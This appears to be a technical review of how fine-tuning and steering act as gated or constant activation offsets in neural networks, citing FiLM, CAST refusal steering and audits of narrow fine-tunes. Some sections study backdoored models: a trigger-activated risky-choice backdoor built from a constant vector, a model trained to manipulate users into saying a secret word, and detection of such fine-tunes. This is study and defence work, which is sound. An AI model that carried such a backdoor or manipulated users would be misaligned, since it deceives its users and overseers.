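Perez and colleagues also restricted the scales to between 0 and 1, the usual range of a gate. Accuracy was then 95.9%, no better than without scaling. Allowing values from −1 to 1, or any positive value, gave 96.3%. In the unrestricted model, scales ran from −15 to 19 and 36% were negative, so the advantage of scaling seems to come more from large and negative values than from switching features on and off.

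The model trained only with shifts is good evidence that conditional offsets can control complicated behavior. It is weaker evidence for a single gated offset, because the direction of the shift changes with the question. Each block's shifts are a linear function of the question vector q, so together they form the vector

β = q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + q₄₀₉₆b₄₀₉₆ + b₀

This is a sum of offsets gated by the entries of q, and it can vary along 128 independent directions. CLEVR questions require many operations, such as counting, comparing and finding a color, so one direction would hardly be enough.

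### What the scales and shifts represent

Perez and colleagues plotted the scales and shifts that a six-block version of the model produced for 3,000 questions. In the first block, questions about the same attribute clustered together. For example, asking for an object's color and asking whether two objects had the same color produced similar scales and shifts. In the last block, questions clustered by type of reasoning instead, so comparisons of shape, size and material fell together. This arrangement emerged from training, without any built-in division of the network by function.

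FiLM parameters are less orderly within single feature maps. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a review of FiLM and related layers, found one map whose parameters separated questions about objects in front of others from questions about objects behind them. Another map's parameters separated matte objects from shiny ones. Some maps showed clusters with no obvious meaning. In some maps the scale varied most, in others the shift did, and in others both varied. The review concludes that networks do not use FiLM through any single mechanism.

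Perez and colleagues also tested whether they could recombine the parameters. They trained a model on scenes in which cubes were always gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders always red, green, purple or cyan. It scored 98.3% on such scenes but 75.6% when cubes and cylinders swapped colors. To help it count cyan cubes, which it had never seen, they took the parameters for counting cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The method applied to only a third of the questions on the new scenes, and it raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%.

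When the arithmetic corrected an answer, the image network could already compute the right one, but the question network had given it the wrong scales and shifts. Similarly, a fine-tuned model might not show a behavior in a new context because the gate does not respond there, even though the direction would still produce the behavior. Adding the direction by hand could reveal such a behavior where ordinary prompting would miss it.

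### How far the comparison with fine-tuning goes

For a fixed question, a FiLM layer is exactly equivalent to a constant offset combined with a change of weights. If x is the activation at one position in the image, with one number per feature map, the layer adds β + ΔWx to it, where β is a constant vector and ΔW is a diagonal matrix with entries γ_c − 1.

But this is a very restricted change of weights, because each scale reads one feature and can write only to that same feature. A rank-one LoRA can read any direction a and write any other direction b. For example, it could respond to medical vocabulary by adding a direction that promotes harmful advice. A FiLM scale could do that only if a single feature represented both the vocabulary and the harmful advice.

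Unlike fine-tuning, FiLM computes its scales and shifts from a separate input, the question, so the image network in effect has different weights for each question. Fine-tuned weights are the same for every prompt, so the offset they produce can vary only with the activation they multiply. A language model also receives the instruction, any trigger and the material to work on as one text. For a trigger at the start of a prompt to affect the offset at the end, attention must first carry information about the trigger to the later tokens.

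Perez and colleagues also trained the image network together with the FiLM parameters, so its later layers could adapt to them, whereas a steering vector has to act on layers trained without it. In an experiment closer to the steering case, they froze the image network and retrained only the question network on 18,000 human-written questions that used new words and concepts. Accuracy on such questions rose from 56.6% to 75.9%. Changing only the scales and shifts therefore improved accuracy considerably, although the frozen network had already learned to work with FiLM.

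### Gates that keep training narrow

A network with FiLM can still lose old behavior when it is trained on new data. When Perez and colleagues then trained the whole model on 30,000 examples with the swapped colors, its accuracy on the original color scheme fell from 98.3% to 80.8%. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task overwrites weights that another task needs.

In *Alleviating Catastrophic Forgetting Using Context-Dependent Gating and Synaptic Stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) used gates to reduce how much a network forgets earlier tasks as it learns new ones. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits on 100 tasks in sequence, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image by a different fixed rule. Without gating, average accuracy over all 100 tasks was 19.1% at the end of training. Context-dependent gating picks a random 80% of the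 hidden units for each task and multiplies their activity by zero during both training and testing. These units don't contribute to the gradient, so training on that task doesn't change their weights.

With gating alone, accuracy was 97.1% after 10 tasks but 61.4% after 100. The overlap between tasks probably explains the decline. If each task uses a random fifth of the units, a given unit is active in about two of the first 10 tasks but about 20 of 100. Masse and colleagues therefore added stabilization, a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. They tried two ways of estimating which weights mattered, synaptic intelligence (SI) and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and compared gating with other ways of telling the network which task it was doing:

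| Method | Accuracy after 100 tasks with SI | With EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization alone | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| With an additive task signal | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| With an additive signal and five separate subnetworks | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| With context-dependent gating | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The additive signal is a task-dependent offset with trainable weights. It helped, but less than fixed random gates. In principle, the signal could have turned units off through the ReLU, as in the example of the red and orange objects, but training apparently did not produce an arrangement as good as random gating.

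These results predict narrow generalization when different contexts use different units. A behavior trained in one context should have little effect in another, and the effect should grow as the contexts share more units. Useful learning does not carry over either. Masse and colleagues also had to tell the network which task it was facing. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) distinguishes such external cues from gates computed from a network's own activity, which are the only gates available to a fine-tuned language model.

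### What multiplication adds

An offset from a second input is purely additive, while a gate multiplies. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, analyze this difference. If a layer receives an activation x and a context z side by side, as one long vector, its output is a sum of a part that depends on x and a part that depends on z. The context can only shift the output. They compare this with a layer of the form

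f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b

where W is a three-dimensional array of weights. The first term lets the context change the matrix that multiplies x. FiLM is the special case in which this matrix is diagonal.

A deep network of ordinary layers can approximate any such function, so the practical difference is how many parameters it needs. In tests on simple functions, the number of parameters an ordinary network needed to learn gating seemed to grow exponentially with the size of the input, while with a multiplicative layer it grew quadratically. Ordinary networks had the advantage when the target was a plain sum. FiLM performed only slightly worse without scales, which is compatible with these results because CLEVR is a fixed task with a lot of data and the image network had several nonlinear layers after each shift.

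Jayakumar and colleagues expect multiplicative layers to share learning between similar contexts while keeping dissimilar ones from interfering with each other. They tested this on a set of tasks that each involved learning one curve, either a straight line or a sine wave. Ordinary networks could not make good use of a label that identified the task. A network with a multiplicative layer learned both kinds of curve better, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. In a harder test, an agent learned 30 video-game levels. A multiplicative layer did at least as well when it computed its context from the agent's internal state as when it received the name of the level. This shows that gates can be effective without an external label. Computing context from internal state is also closer to what happens in a language model than either FiLM or random gating is.

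The context can also change weights throughout a network. In *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict physical and biological systems, such as populations of predators and prey, under varying conditions. The weights for each condition are the shared weights plus a mixture of at most two fixed weight changes, so adapting to a new condition means learning only the proportions of the mixture. They prove that when the system's equations depend linearly on the quantities that vary between conditions, the gradients for different conditions span at most as many directions as there are varying quantities. This fits the earlier argument that a narrow fine-tune may need few directions, though language is far less regular than these equations.

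### Why shared pathways can win

A network may be able to learn a behavior either separately for each context or once for all of them. Both versions can fit the training data perfectly, but only the shared one carries over to new contexts. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, work out which version gradient descent learns in a gated linear network, where every layer is linear but gates turn parts of the network on or off for each example.

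The network has M kinds of input and M kinds of output. Each kind of input has its own first layer, each kind of output has its own last layer, and all of them can share one middle layer. A task links one kind of input to one kind of output, and the gates turn off the first and last layers that the task does not need. The gates come with the training data, so the theory describes learning with given gates and does not explain how a network would learn them.

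Because the network is linear between gates, learning splits into separate patterns, each with a single strength per layer. Let B₁ be a pattern's strength in the first and last layers, and B₂ its strength in the middle layer. During training they grow at rates proportional to

- (1/M)B₂B₁(S − B₂B₁²D) for B₁
- B₁²(S − B₂B₁²D) for B₂

Here S measures how strongly the input predicts the output in the data, and D measures how much the input varies. The bracketed term is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero. The factor 1/M appears because each first or last layer is used in only 1/M of the tasks, while the middle layer is used in all of them and receives a gradient from each.

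The same reasoning applies to a pathway reserved for a single input-output pair, whose middle layer learns from only one of the M² tasks. With M = 10 and equal starting weights, the middle layer of the shared pathway initially learns 100 times as fast as that of a reserved pathway. If a network contains both kinds, the shared pathway removes most of the error before the reserved ones have grown much, leaving little gradient to train them. Saxe and colleagues call this a race between pathways.

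Shared pathways have a smaller advantage when training covers fewer pairs of input and output types. In simulations, error on untrained pairs was large when each type of input appeared with only a few types of output. When training covered about 40% of the pairs, the network reliably learned the shared solution and handled the remaining pairs without further training. The threshold was similar for handwritten digits with 10,000 tasks and for small photographs with 1,600.

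The theory therefore predicts that a behavior trained in many contexts will generalize broadly, even if a separate rule for each context would fit the data equally well. With training in only one or two contexts, the shared solution has much less of an advantage over separate rules. A narrow fine-tune may still generalize broadly, because pretraining has already given the language model representations that many contexts share. In the earlier numerical example, the component common to all text was enough to spread a behavior trained in one domain to others.

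The result also depends on small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights fitted the training tasks equally well but did not generalize to untrained pairs, because their internal representations hardly changed. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, and the approximation that Malladi and colleagues found accurate for many language tasks describes training in which representations stay nearly fixed. The race may therefore matter more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. LoRA could be an exception, since its correction is a product of two matrices and normally starts at zero.

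### Steering with a hand-built gate

Researchers can also add a gate to a steering vector themselves, usually because a constant vector acts on every prompt. A constant refusal vector, for example, makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, deal with this by using two vectors. A behavior vector v produces refusal, and a condition vector c helps detect the prompts that should get it. Their method, CAST, computes

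h' = h + f(s)αv

where α sets the strength, s measures how closely the activation h aligns with c, and f is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. This is a gated offset with a gate that is either fully on or fully off. Apart from a small nonlinear adjustment, s is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c.

To find v, they paired 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, and extracted the main direction separating the two sets of activations. They found c the same way, using 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 harmless ones. They then ran a search to choose the layer, the threshold and whether the gate should open above or below it. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate reads layer 7 and opens when s is below 0.048. The method can add v at other layers, and once the gate opens, it keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

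They tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that had played no part in building the vectors. The figures for three of the seven models give the percentage of prompts refused:

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, original | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

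In all seven models, the constant version of the vector increased refusals of both kinds of prompt. The gate makes the vector selective but doesn't change it, so it cannot fix a vector that produces the wrong behavior on the prompts where the gate switches it on. Its benefit also depends on how well the model already separates the two kinds of prompt. Adding more examples soon stopped improving CAST, and Lee and colleagues suggest this is because it relies on existing representations. Some methods for steering reasoning models use a trained classifier as the gate instead.

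Lee and colleagues also combined gates so that a model refused requests involving either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a gate made a model refuse everything outside one chosen subject. This worked on kinds of request that were not in the data used to build the condition vector, such as gambling and malware, because the reversed gate opens for anything that does not resemble the chosen subject. It worked better when the subject was hate speech than when it was legal advice, which is closer in meaning to the other categories and harder to separate from them with a single threshold.

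## Fine-tuned models that carry one constant vector

Researchers build CAST's gate by hand, but in an ordinary fine-tune, training either produces a gate or leaves the offset on everywhere. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B added nearly the same direction at every token they examined, including tokens in text unrelated to the training data. A single vector could often replace the fine-tune.

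### Out-of-context reasoning

The study is about out-of-context reasoning, in which a language model applies information from its fine-tuning data to questions that look quite different from that data. For example, if the fine-tuning text describes a fictional chatbot called Pangolin that speaks German, the model may reply in German when a prompt addresses it as Pangolin. This matters for safety because a model might combine scattered facts from its training to work out that it is being tested.

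Wang and colleagues used four tasks from earlier research:

- In the risk task, each training question offers a safe option and a risky one, such as a meme certain to get 100 likes or one that could get either 1,000 or none. One model learns always to choose the risky option, another the safe one. The test asks the model about its own attitude to risk, which the training data never mention.
- In the backdoor task, the model learns to choose the risky option when the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. The test asks whether it has a backdoor.
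- In the city task, the training data give distances and directions between known cities and a disguised one, such as "City 12345". The test asks for the city's real name and other facts about it.
- In the function task, the training data give inputs and outputs of a mathematical function with a meaningless six-letter name. The test asks the model to describe the function in words or code.

Passing any of these tests means that the trained behavior has spread to a new kind of question.

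The LoRAs had rank 64 and changed only the MLPs. Some covered every layer, while others changed only the MLP's output matrix D in one layer. Apart from the backdoor, the single-layer LoRAs did at least as well on the tests as those on all layers. The best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for the city Tokyo and 2 for the function 3x + 2. LoRAs on all layers almost never identified a disguised city or function, probably because they overfitted the training questions.

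The measurements of direction all come from single-layer LoRAs. A fine-tune that changes every layer has more ways to depart from a single offset.

### One direction out of 64

The cosine similarities are close to 1 on both a training example and the passage about Trafalgar. This is informative because a rank-64 change to D can write 64 directions, and nothing in the design limited it to one. The sum over training examples predicts this result when every example requires much the same correction. The published comparison covers the risk, city and function tasks but not the backdoor.

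It is less clear that the offset was constant. Wang and colleagues call it a constant steering vector in their summary, but they conclude from the cosine similarities that the LoRA learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction". The second description fits the evidence better, since cosines don't measure length. They also excluded the earliest tokens because the offsets there were sometimes unusually long, so the length varied at least at those tokens. Preliminary experiments with a smaller LoRA make it less likely that the offset changed sign. On about 90 tokens of an unrelated passage, every cosine was close to +1 except those involving the first token.

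Even a strictly constant vector would have slightly different effects at different tokens in this model. Gemma 3 normalizes the MLP's output, dividing it by a measure of its size, before adding it to the residual stream, so a vector added before that step contributes more to the stream where the MLP's output is small.

For the risk task, the direction had a recognizable meaning. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that converts the last layer's activations into token scores. For a model trained to choose safely, the highest-scoring tokens included words for caution, lowering and reduction in several languages, although the top ten also included the unrelated word "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave only unrelated word fragments.

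### Replacing the LoRA with a vector

Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from each LoRA, either by taking the main direction of its offsets over 20 tokens or by scaling those offsets to the same length and averaging them. They set the vector's strength to the LoRA's average strength along that direction, so this was close to a fair test of whether the vector alone could reproduce the LoRA's effect. On the function task, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, but overall they generalized less well and their results varied more.

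Vectors trained directly on the task matched or beat the LoRAs on the risk, city and function tests. But the comparison between trained and extracted vectors is not entirely even. For cities and functions, the researchers gated the trained vector by hand, adding it only at the tokens of the codename, such as "City 12345". They added the extracted vectors unconditionally. Some of the extracted vectors' disadvantage may therefore come from the missing gate rather than from a worse direction.

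In the risk task, the trained vector acted at the last token before the answer, regardless of the question. The model described itself as risk-seeking or cautious to match the vector.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* extends the test to two more behaviors. One model learned to write insecure code. Another learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The figures give the percentage of answers in which the model correctly described its trained behavior:

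| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-one LoRA, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-one LoRA is a gated offset by construction, so comparing it with constant vectors shows how much the gate adds. Replacing the LoRA with an extracted vector lost at most 9 points, and the trained vectors lost nothing. An input-dependent gate apparently adds little for these self-descriptions. The word game did benefit from a larger LoRA on all layers, possibly because the game is more complex.

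The vectors were specific to each behavior. Vectors for risk and for insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and a vector from one domain produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10% to 22% of the time. A model that learned both behaviors would probably need at least two offsets.

More than one vector can produce the same behavior. For a disguised function, Wang and colleagues took the average activation for the function's real name and subtracted the activation for its codename. Adding this difference worked well in early layers, yet the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors learned from different random seeds also had low similarity with one another. In the preliminary work on safe choices, the trained vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the vector extracted from the LoRA. Many different directions can evidently lead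 the later layers to the same concept, so removing one from a model may leave others with a similar effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as caution, and that its circuits already use these representations in many tasks. Training only has to learn a vector that activates the right representation. This would explain why training on multiple-choice gambles changes how a model describes itself. It also makes the prediction more specific, because a constant offset should then spread a behavior to the kinds of question on which later layers already use the concept, even if the training data contain no such questions.

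### A constant vector that implements a backdoor

The constant vector that gave Gemma 3 a working backdoor acted only at the last token. The trigger was in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question.

Attention can make the vector's effect depend on the trigger. If h is the activation at the last token, steering changes it to h + v. Leaving normalization aside, an attention head with query matrix Q then computes the query Qh + Qv. Its score for an earlier token j, which has key kⱼ, changes by

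(Qv)·kⱼ

The vector v is constant, but this change depends on which keys are in the prompt. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) states that steering a query changes the attention weights if and only if it shifts the scores of some keys more than others.

A small shift in attention scores can have a large effect. Suppose the last token gives the trigger 2% of its attention, and steering with the vector raises the trigger's score by 4 relative to every other token. The softmax multiplies the trigger's share by e⁴, or about 55, before rescaling the total to 1, so the trigger ends up with about 53% of the attention. In a prompt without the trigger, no token has a matching key, so the same vector leaves the attention pattern roughly unchanged.

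Wang and colleagues propose that the value vectors at the trigger's tokens happen to contain a direction that promotes risk. Training would then only have to find a v whose queries match those tokens' keys, so that attention brings in the risk direction whenever the trigger is present. The safe default could come from another part of v's effect. Cheng and colleagues show that a steering vector's contribution through an attention head's value and output matrices depends only on the vector. That contribution could therefore push towards safety on every prompt.

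The evidence for the role of queries comes from a patching experiment. The researchers restored the last token's queries to their unsteered values from layer i through the last layer, varying i. The backdoor trigger stopped working when the patch covered all layers.

The backdoor therefore needs the changed queries. The experiment restored every head at once and did not alter the values, so it does not show that the extra attention goes to the trigger or that the trigger's values contain a risk direction. The result may also depend on the contrast between risky and safe choices. In a preliminary variant, where the model had to behave normally rather than safely when the trigger was absent, accuracy on unseen examples was much lower.

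In this model, the gate is in the frozen attention layers. Triggers that researchers plant by ordinary fine-tuning may work differently, because that training can also change the attention matrices.

Models with the LoRA or the vector both failed the backdoor's out-of-context test, doing worse than the original model when asked whether they had a backdoor. Because the LoRA also failed, the test cannot show whether a constant vector is too simple for this kind of self-knowledge. Gemma 3 12B may be too small for it, or the earlier success in a larger model may have been partly luck.

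### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

A near-constant offset should be detectable without any knowledge of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six were trained to give hints about a secret word in a game. The last was trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

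Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts.
2. Record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. For each of the five positions, average the fine-tuned model's activations and subtract the original model's average.
4. Interpret the resulting vectors by converting them into tokens and by using them for steering.

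The researchers mostly converted a vector into tokens by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word an activation represents. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a refinement for detecting backdoors, which estimates how later layers would transform the difference and then interprets the result.

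Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model by adding the difference to every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests, using the highest strength at which the text stayed coherent. The answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. This steering amplified an offset that the model already had, so it shows what the direction represents but does not test whether the offset at its natural size is enough to produce the behavior.

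They then gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. A second AI model, given the right answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

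| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reran this kind of audit on three models trained on harmful advice. Agents with the activation differences averaged 3.55, compared with 1.80 for agents that could only chat with the models. The differences also did better on average than two newer methods that train a model to describe activations in words.

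When Minder and colleagues retrained three small models with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, they found slightly stronger traces. In a harder test, they subtracted the activations of the model before any chat training. The difference then included everything the model had learned in becoming an assistant, but the agent identified the narrow subject about equally well.

### Why the trace means that the gate leaks

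Suppose the offset is g(x)v, where g(x) is the gate and v is a fixed vector. The average difference over many texts is then v times the average of g(x). If the gate opened only for text about cakes, it would be zero on almost all web pages, and the average difference would be close to zero. A readable average therefore means that the gate is partly open on text unrelated to the training data. It doesn't establish that there is only one direction, because several offsets would also produce an average.

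A leak is especially likely in the first few tokens. After one or two words, a model has little information about whether a text concerns cakes, so even a well-trained gate might still be open. The traces generally contained less information further into the text, as expected if the gate closes as evidence accumulates. At later positions, up to about the 128th token, the agent's grades varied more, but the differences still contained information about the training subject.

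Minder and colleagues also tested whether the offset affects predictions on ordinary text. They replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference vector with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. It improved predictions on ordinary text in a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the offset had been making those predictions worse. In a small Gemma model, it slightly worsened predictions on ordinary text, but replacing the activation along other directions had a similar effect.

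In the earlier numerical example, benign data begin to counteract an offset once the offset makes benign answers worse. Adding ordinary text to the training data should therefore shrink the trace, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 synthetic documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 in any setting. With twice as much ordinary text as synthetic, steering with the difference had almost no effect beyond the baseline.

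But mixing in ordinary text also weakened what some models learned. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount reduced the trace to its baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trade-off was milder in the other two models. In the models trained on harmful advice, adding chat data weakened the trace but reduced misaligned answers only slightly or not at all. A weak trace on random text is therefore poor evidence that a harmful behavior is gone.

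Broad training leaves much weaker traces. Minder and colleagues saw little or no trace when they compared models before and after general chat training, and only weak traces in models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. The sum over training examples predicts this, since varied examples require different corrections that need not add up to one direction. The narrow fine-tunes that researchers build for experiments may therefore make a single offset look more typical than it is.

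### How much of the offset leaks

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations of models trained to hide a secret word. They compared prompts about the word game with neutral prompts. Their measure is the squared distance between the two models' activations, after rescaling them to the same length, relative to the usual variation between neutral prompts. The square root of the ratio between the two columns gives an estimate of the offset's relative strength on neutral prompts:

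| Model | Shift on game prompts | Shift on neutral prompts | Estimated relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.088 | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | 0.097 | 61% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | 0.101 | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | 0.177 | 50% |

If the whole change lay along one direction, the gate would be about half as open on neutral prompts as on prompts about the game. That is a large leak, though smaller than the 80% in the numerical example. The estimate is rough because part of the change may lie along other directions that appear in only one kind of prompt.

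The secret word was also easiest to recover at tokens before the user's prompt, such as the markers that open the conversation. A transformer computes activations at these tokens without access to later text, so for a given system prompt the offset there is the same whatever the user asks.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, trace a leak to individual neurons. They fine-tuned two small models to name a particular favorite animal. In the late MLPs, each neuron's output weights moved towards the first fragment of the animal's name, roughly in proportion to how active the neuron was in the training context. The sum over training examples predicts this pattern. The correlation between a neuron's activity and its change was moderate, from 0.43 to 0.57.

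Kim and Choi then predicted how much the name's probability would rise in new contexts from their similarity to the training context, computed before any fine-tuning. Across 29 unseen contexts, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.92 and 0.94 in the two models. The probability rose by a factor of about 8,000 when the context asked for a feared animal, 130 inside a list of numbers and 15 after "The capital of France is". The gate therefore reduced the effect in unrelated contexts but never eliminated it.

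They attribute 91% to 99% of the shift to the part of the neurons' activity that is the same at every position, which makes the weight change behave much like a constant bias. A strictly constant bias would not easily produce increases as different as 15-fold and 8,000-fold, so either the activity that varies between positions or the normalization after it must matter in some contexts.

An offset that is added on every prompt can still have a narrow meaning. Training a model to like, dislike or merely mention an animal promoted the animal's name about equally. In the model trained on the chub, a fish, the fragment "ch" was among the most strongly promoted tokens at number positions, while "fish" ranked 2,588th. The risk vector in Gemma 3 activated a general concept in a middle layer, while the animal vector mostly promoted one word fragment near the output. How far a behavior spreads depends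 on which inputs open the gate and how later layers use the offset.

A leak may also be too weak to change what a model writes. The agents in the audits often failed to find the training subject by chatting, although the offset was present from the first token. *Diff Mining* (2026) detects such small effects by comparing the two models' scores for the next token. In the model that had learned from lists of numbers to prefer cats, tokens such as "kitten" and "pet" stood out, so the offset affected the scores even where it was too weak to determine the answer.

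### Fine-tunes that do not reduce to a vector

The results were less favorable in the experiment that rewarded a model for unusual answers. It consisted of 20 fine-tunes of Qwen1.5-14B, each with a rank-two LoRA on all 48 layers. An AI judge described how each LoRA, and the vector extracted from it, changed the model's answers to 96 new prompts. A score measured how well the two sets of descriptions matched.

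Only five of the 20 LoRA fine-tunes corresponded to a linear, interpretable vector. Four of these vectors made the model ask follow-up questions, preach, show empathy and emphasize that it was an AI, respectively. The fifth had a less obvious meaning, but subtracting it produced alliterative, poetic text. One of the other 15 fine-tunes made the model rude in almost every answer, but its vector could not reproduce the rudeness.

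The scores did not sharply separate success from failure. All 20 fell between about 0.71 and 0.86, and the rude model scored 0.80, near the middle. The score also depends on the judge's descriptions, which might match in general terms but miss the most important change. Averaging can also lose information, as it does in some image generators, so a LoRA may have used a simple offset even if its vector failed.

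Still, the sum over training examples would predict this difference from the Gemma 3 results. In the risk task, every example pushed the model towards the same kind of choice. The reward for unusual answers had no target behavior, so one prompt could push the model towards rudeness and another towards poetry, and the 48 adapters could each learn a different part of the change. These fine-tunes would therefore be less likely to settle on one direction than a fine-tune that trains a single behavior.

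## Reinforcement learning with constant vectors in reasoning models and image generators

In most of the work so far, researchers trained a model's weights and then looked for a vector. They can instead freeze the weights and train only a constant vector at each layer, so any improvement comes without a learned gate. Several groups have done this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

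### One vector per layer

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems. The model wrote several solutions to each problem and got a reward for those that contained the correct answer in a required format. Training raised the probability of solutions that scored above the average for that problem. The paper compares training every weight with training only one vector per layer, which the model adds to the residual stream at every token. Together, these vectors contain 100,000 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, 131,000 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.0016% of its parameters) and 245,000 in Qwen2.5-14B.

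The figures give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Constant vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

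The vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning in six of the seven models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they recovered only about 70% of the gain.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.9% on MATH-500, one of the benchmarks. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.1% for the same model on the same benchmark, with a different prompt and grading method. Much of this model's improvement may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer, a change that adding a constant vector should easily produce.

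The vectors did less well in a second experiment, which also included a rank-four LoRA on each MLP's output matrix. These are the accuracies after training on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and testing on other problems from the same set:

| Model | Constant vectors | Rank-four LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
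| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

In three models the vectors fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed at least half of that gap. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, LoRA led the vectors by an average of 2.2 points and beat them in 13. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vectors fall short because they are the same at every token, though LoRA also had about 18 times as many parameters in the Llama models. The vectors did best when the test problems were harder than the training problems. When trained on GSM8K and tested on competition problems, they beat full fine-tuning in three of the four models.

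*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) compared constant vectors containing 100,352 numbers with a LoRA of exactly the same size. Instead of using an answer key, the training rewards answers that match the majority of the model's 32 to 64 attempts at each problem. The vectors beat the LoRA on all six combinations of model and benchmark, which included questions about pictures and sound. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, for instance, the vectors reached 76.7% and the LoRA 69.3%.

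This is weaker evidence against gates than it looks, because the LoRA changed only query matrices. Changes to query matrices reroute attention and tend to have less effect for their size. A small LoRA on an output matrix would have been a better control, because it adds gated offsets.

Full fine-tuning still did better than the vectors on five of the six. The gap was especially wide in the test where Vakada and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers, where full fine-tuning scored 87.9% and the vectors scored 75.5%. However, they trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so the fully fine-tuned model may have memorized some answers. Vectors trained without the answer key also improved results on 4,500 other problems, raising accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%.

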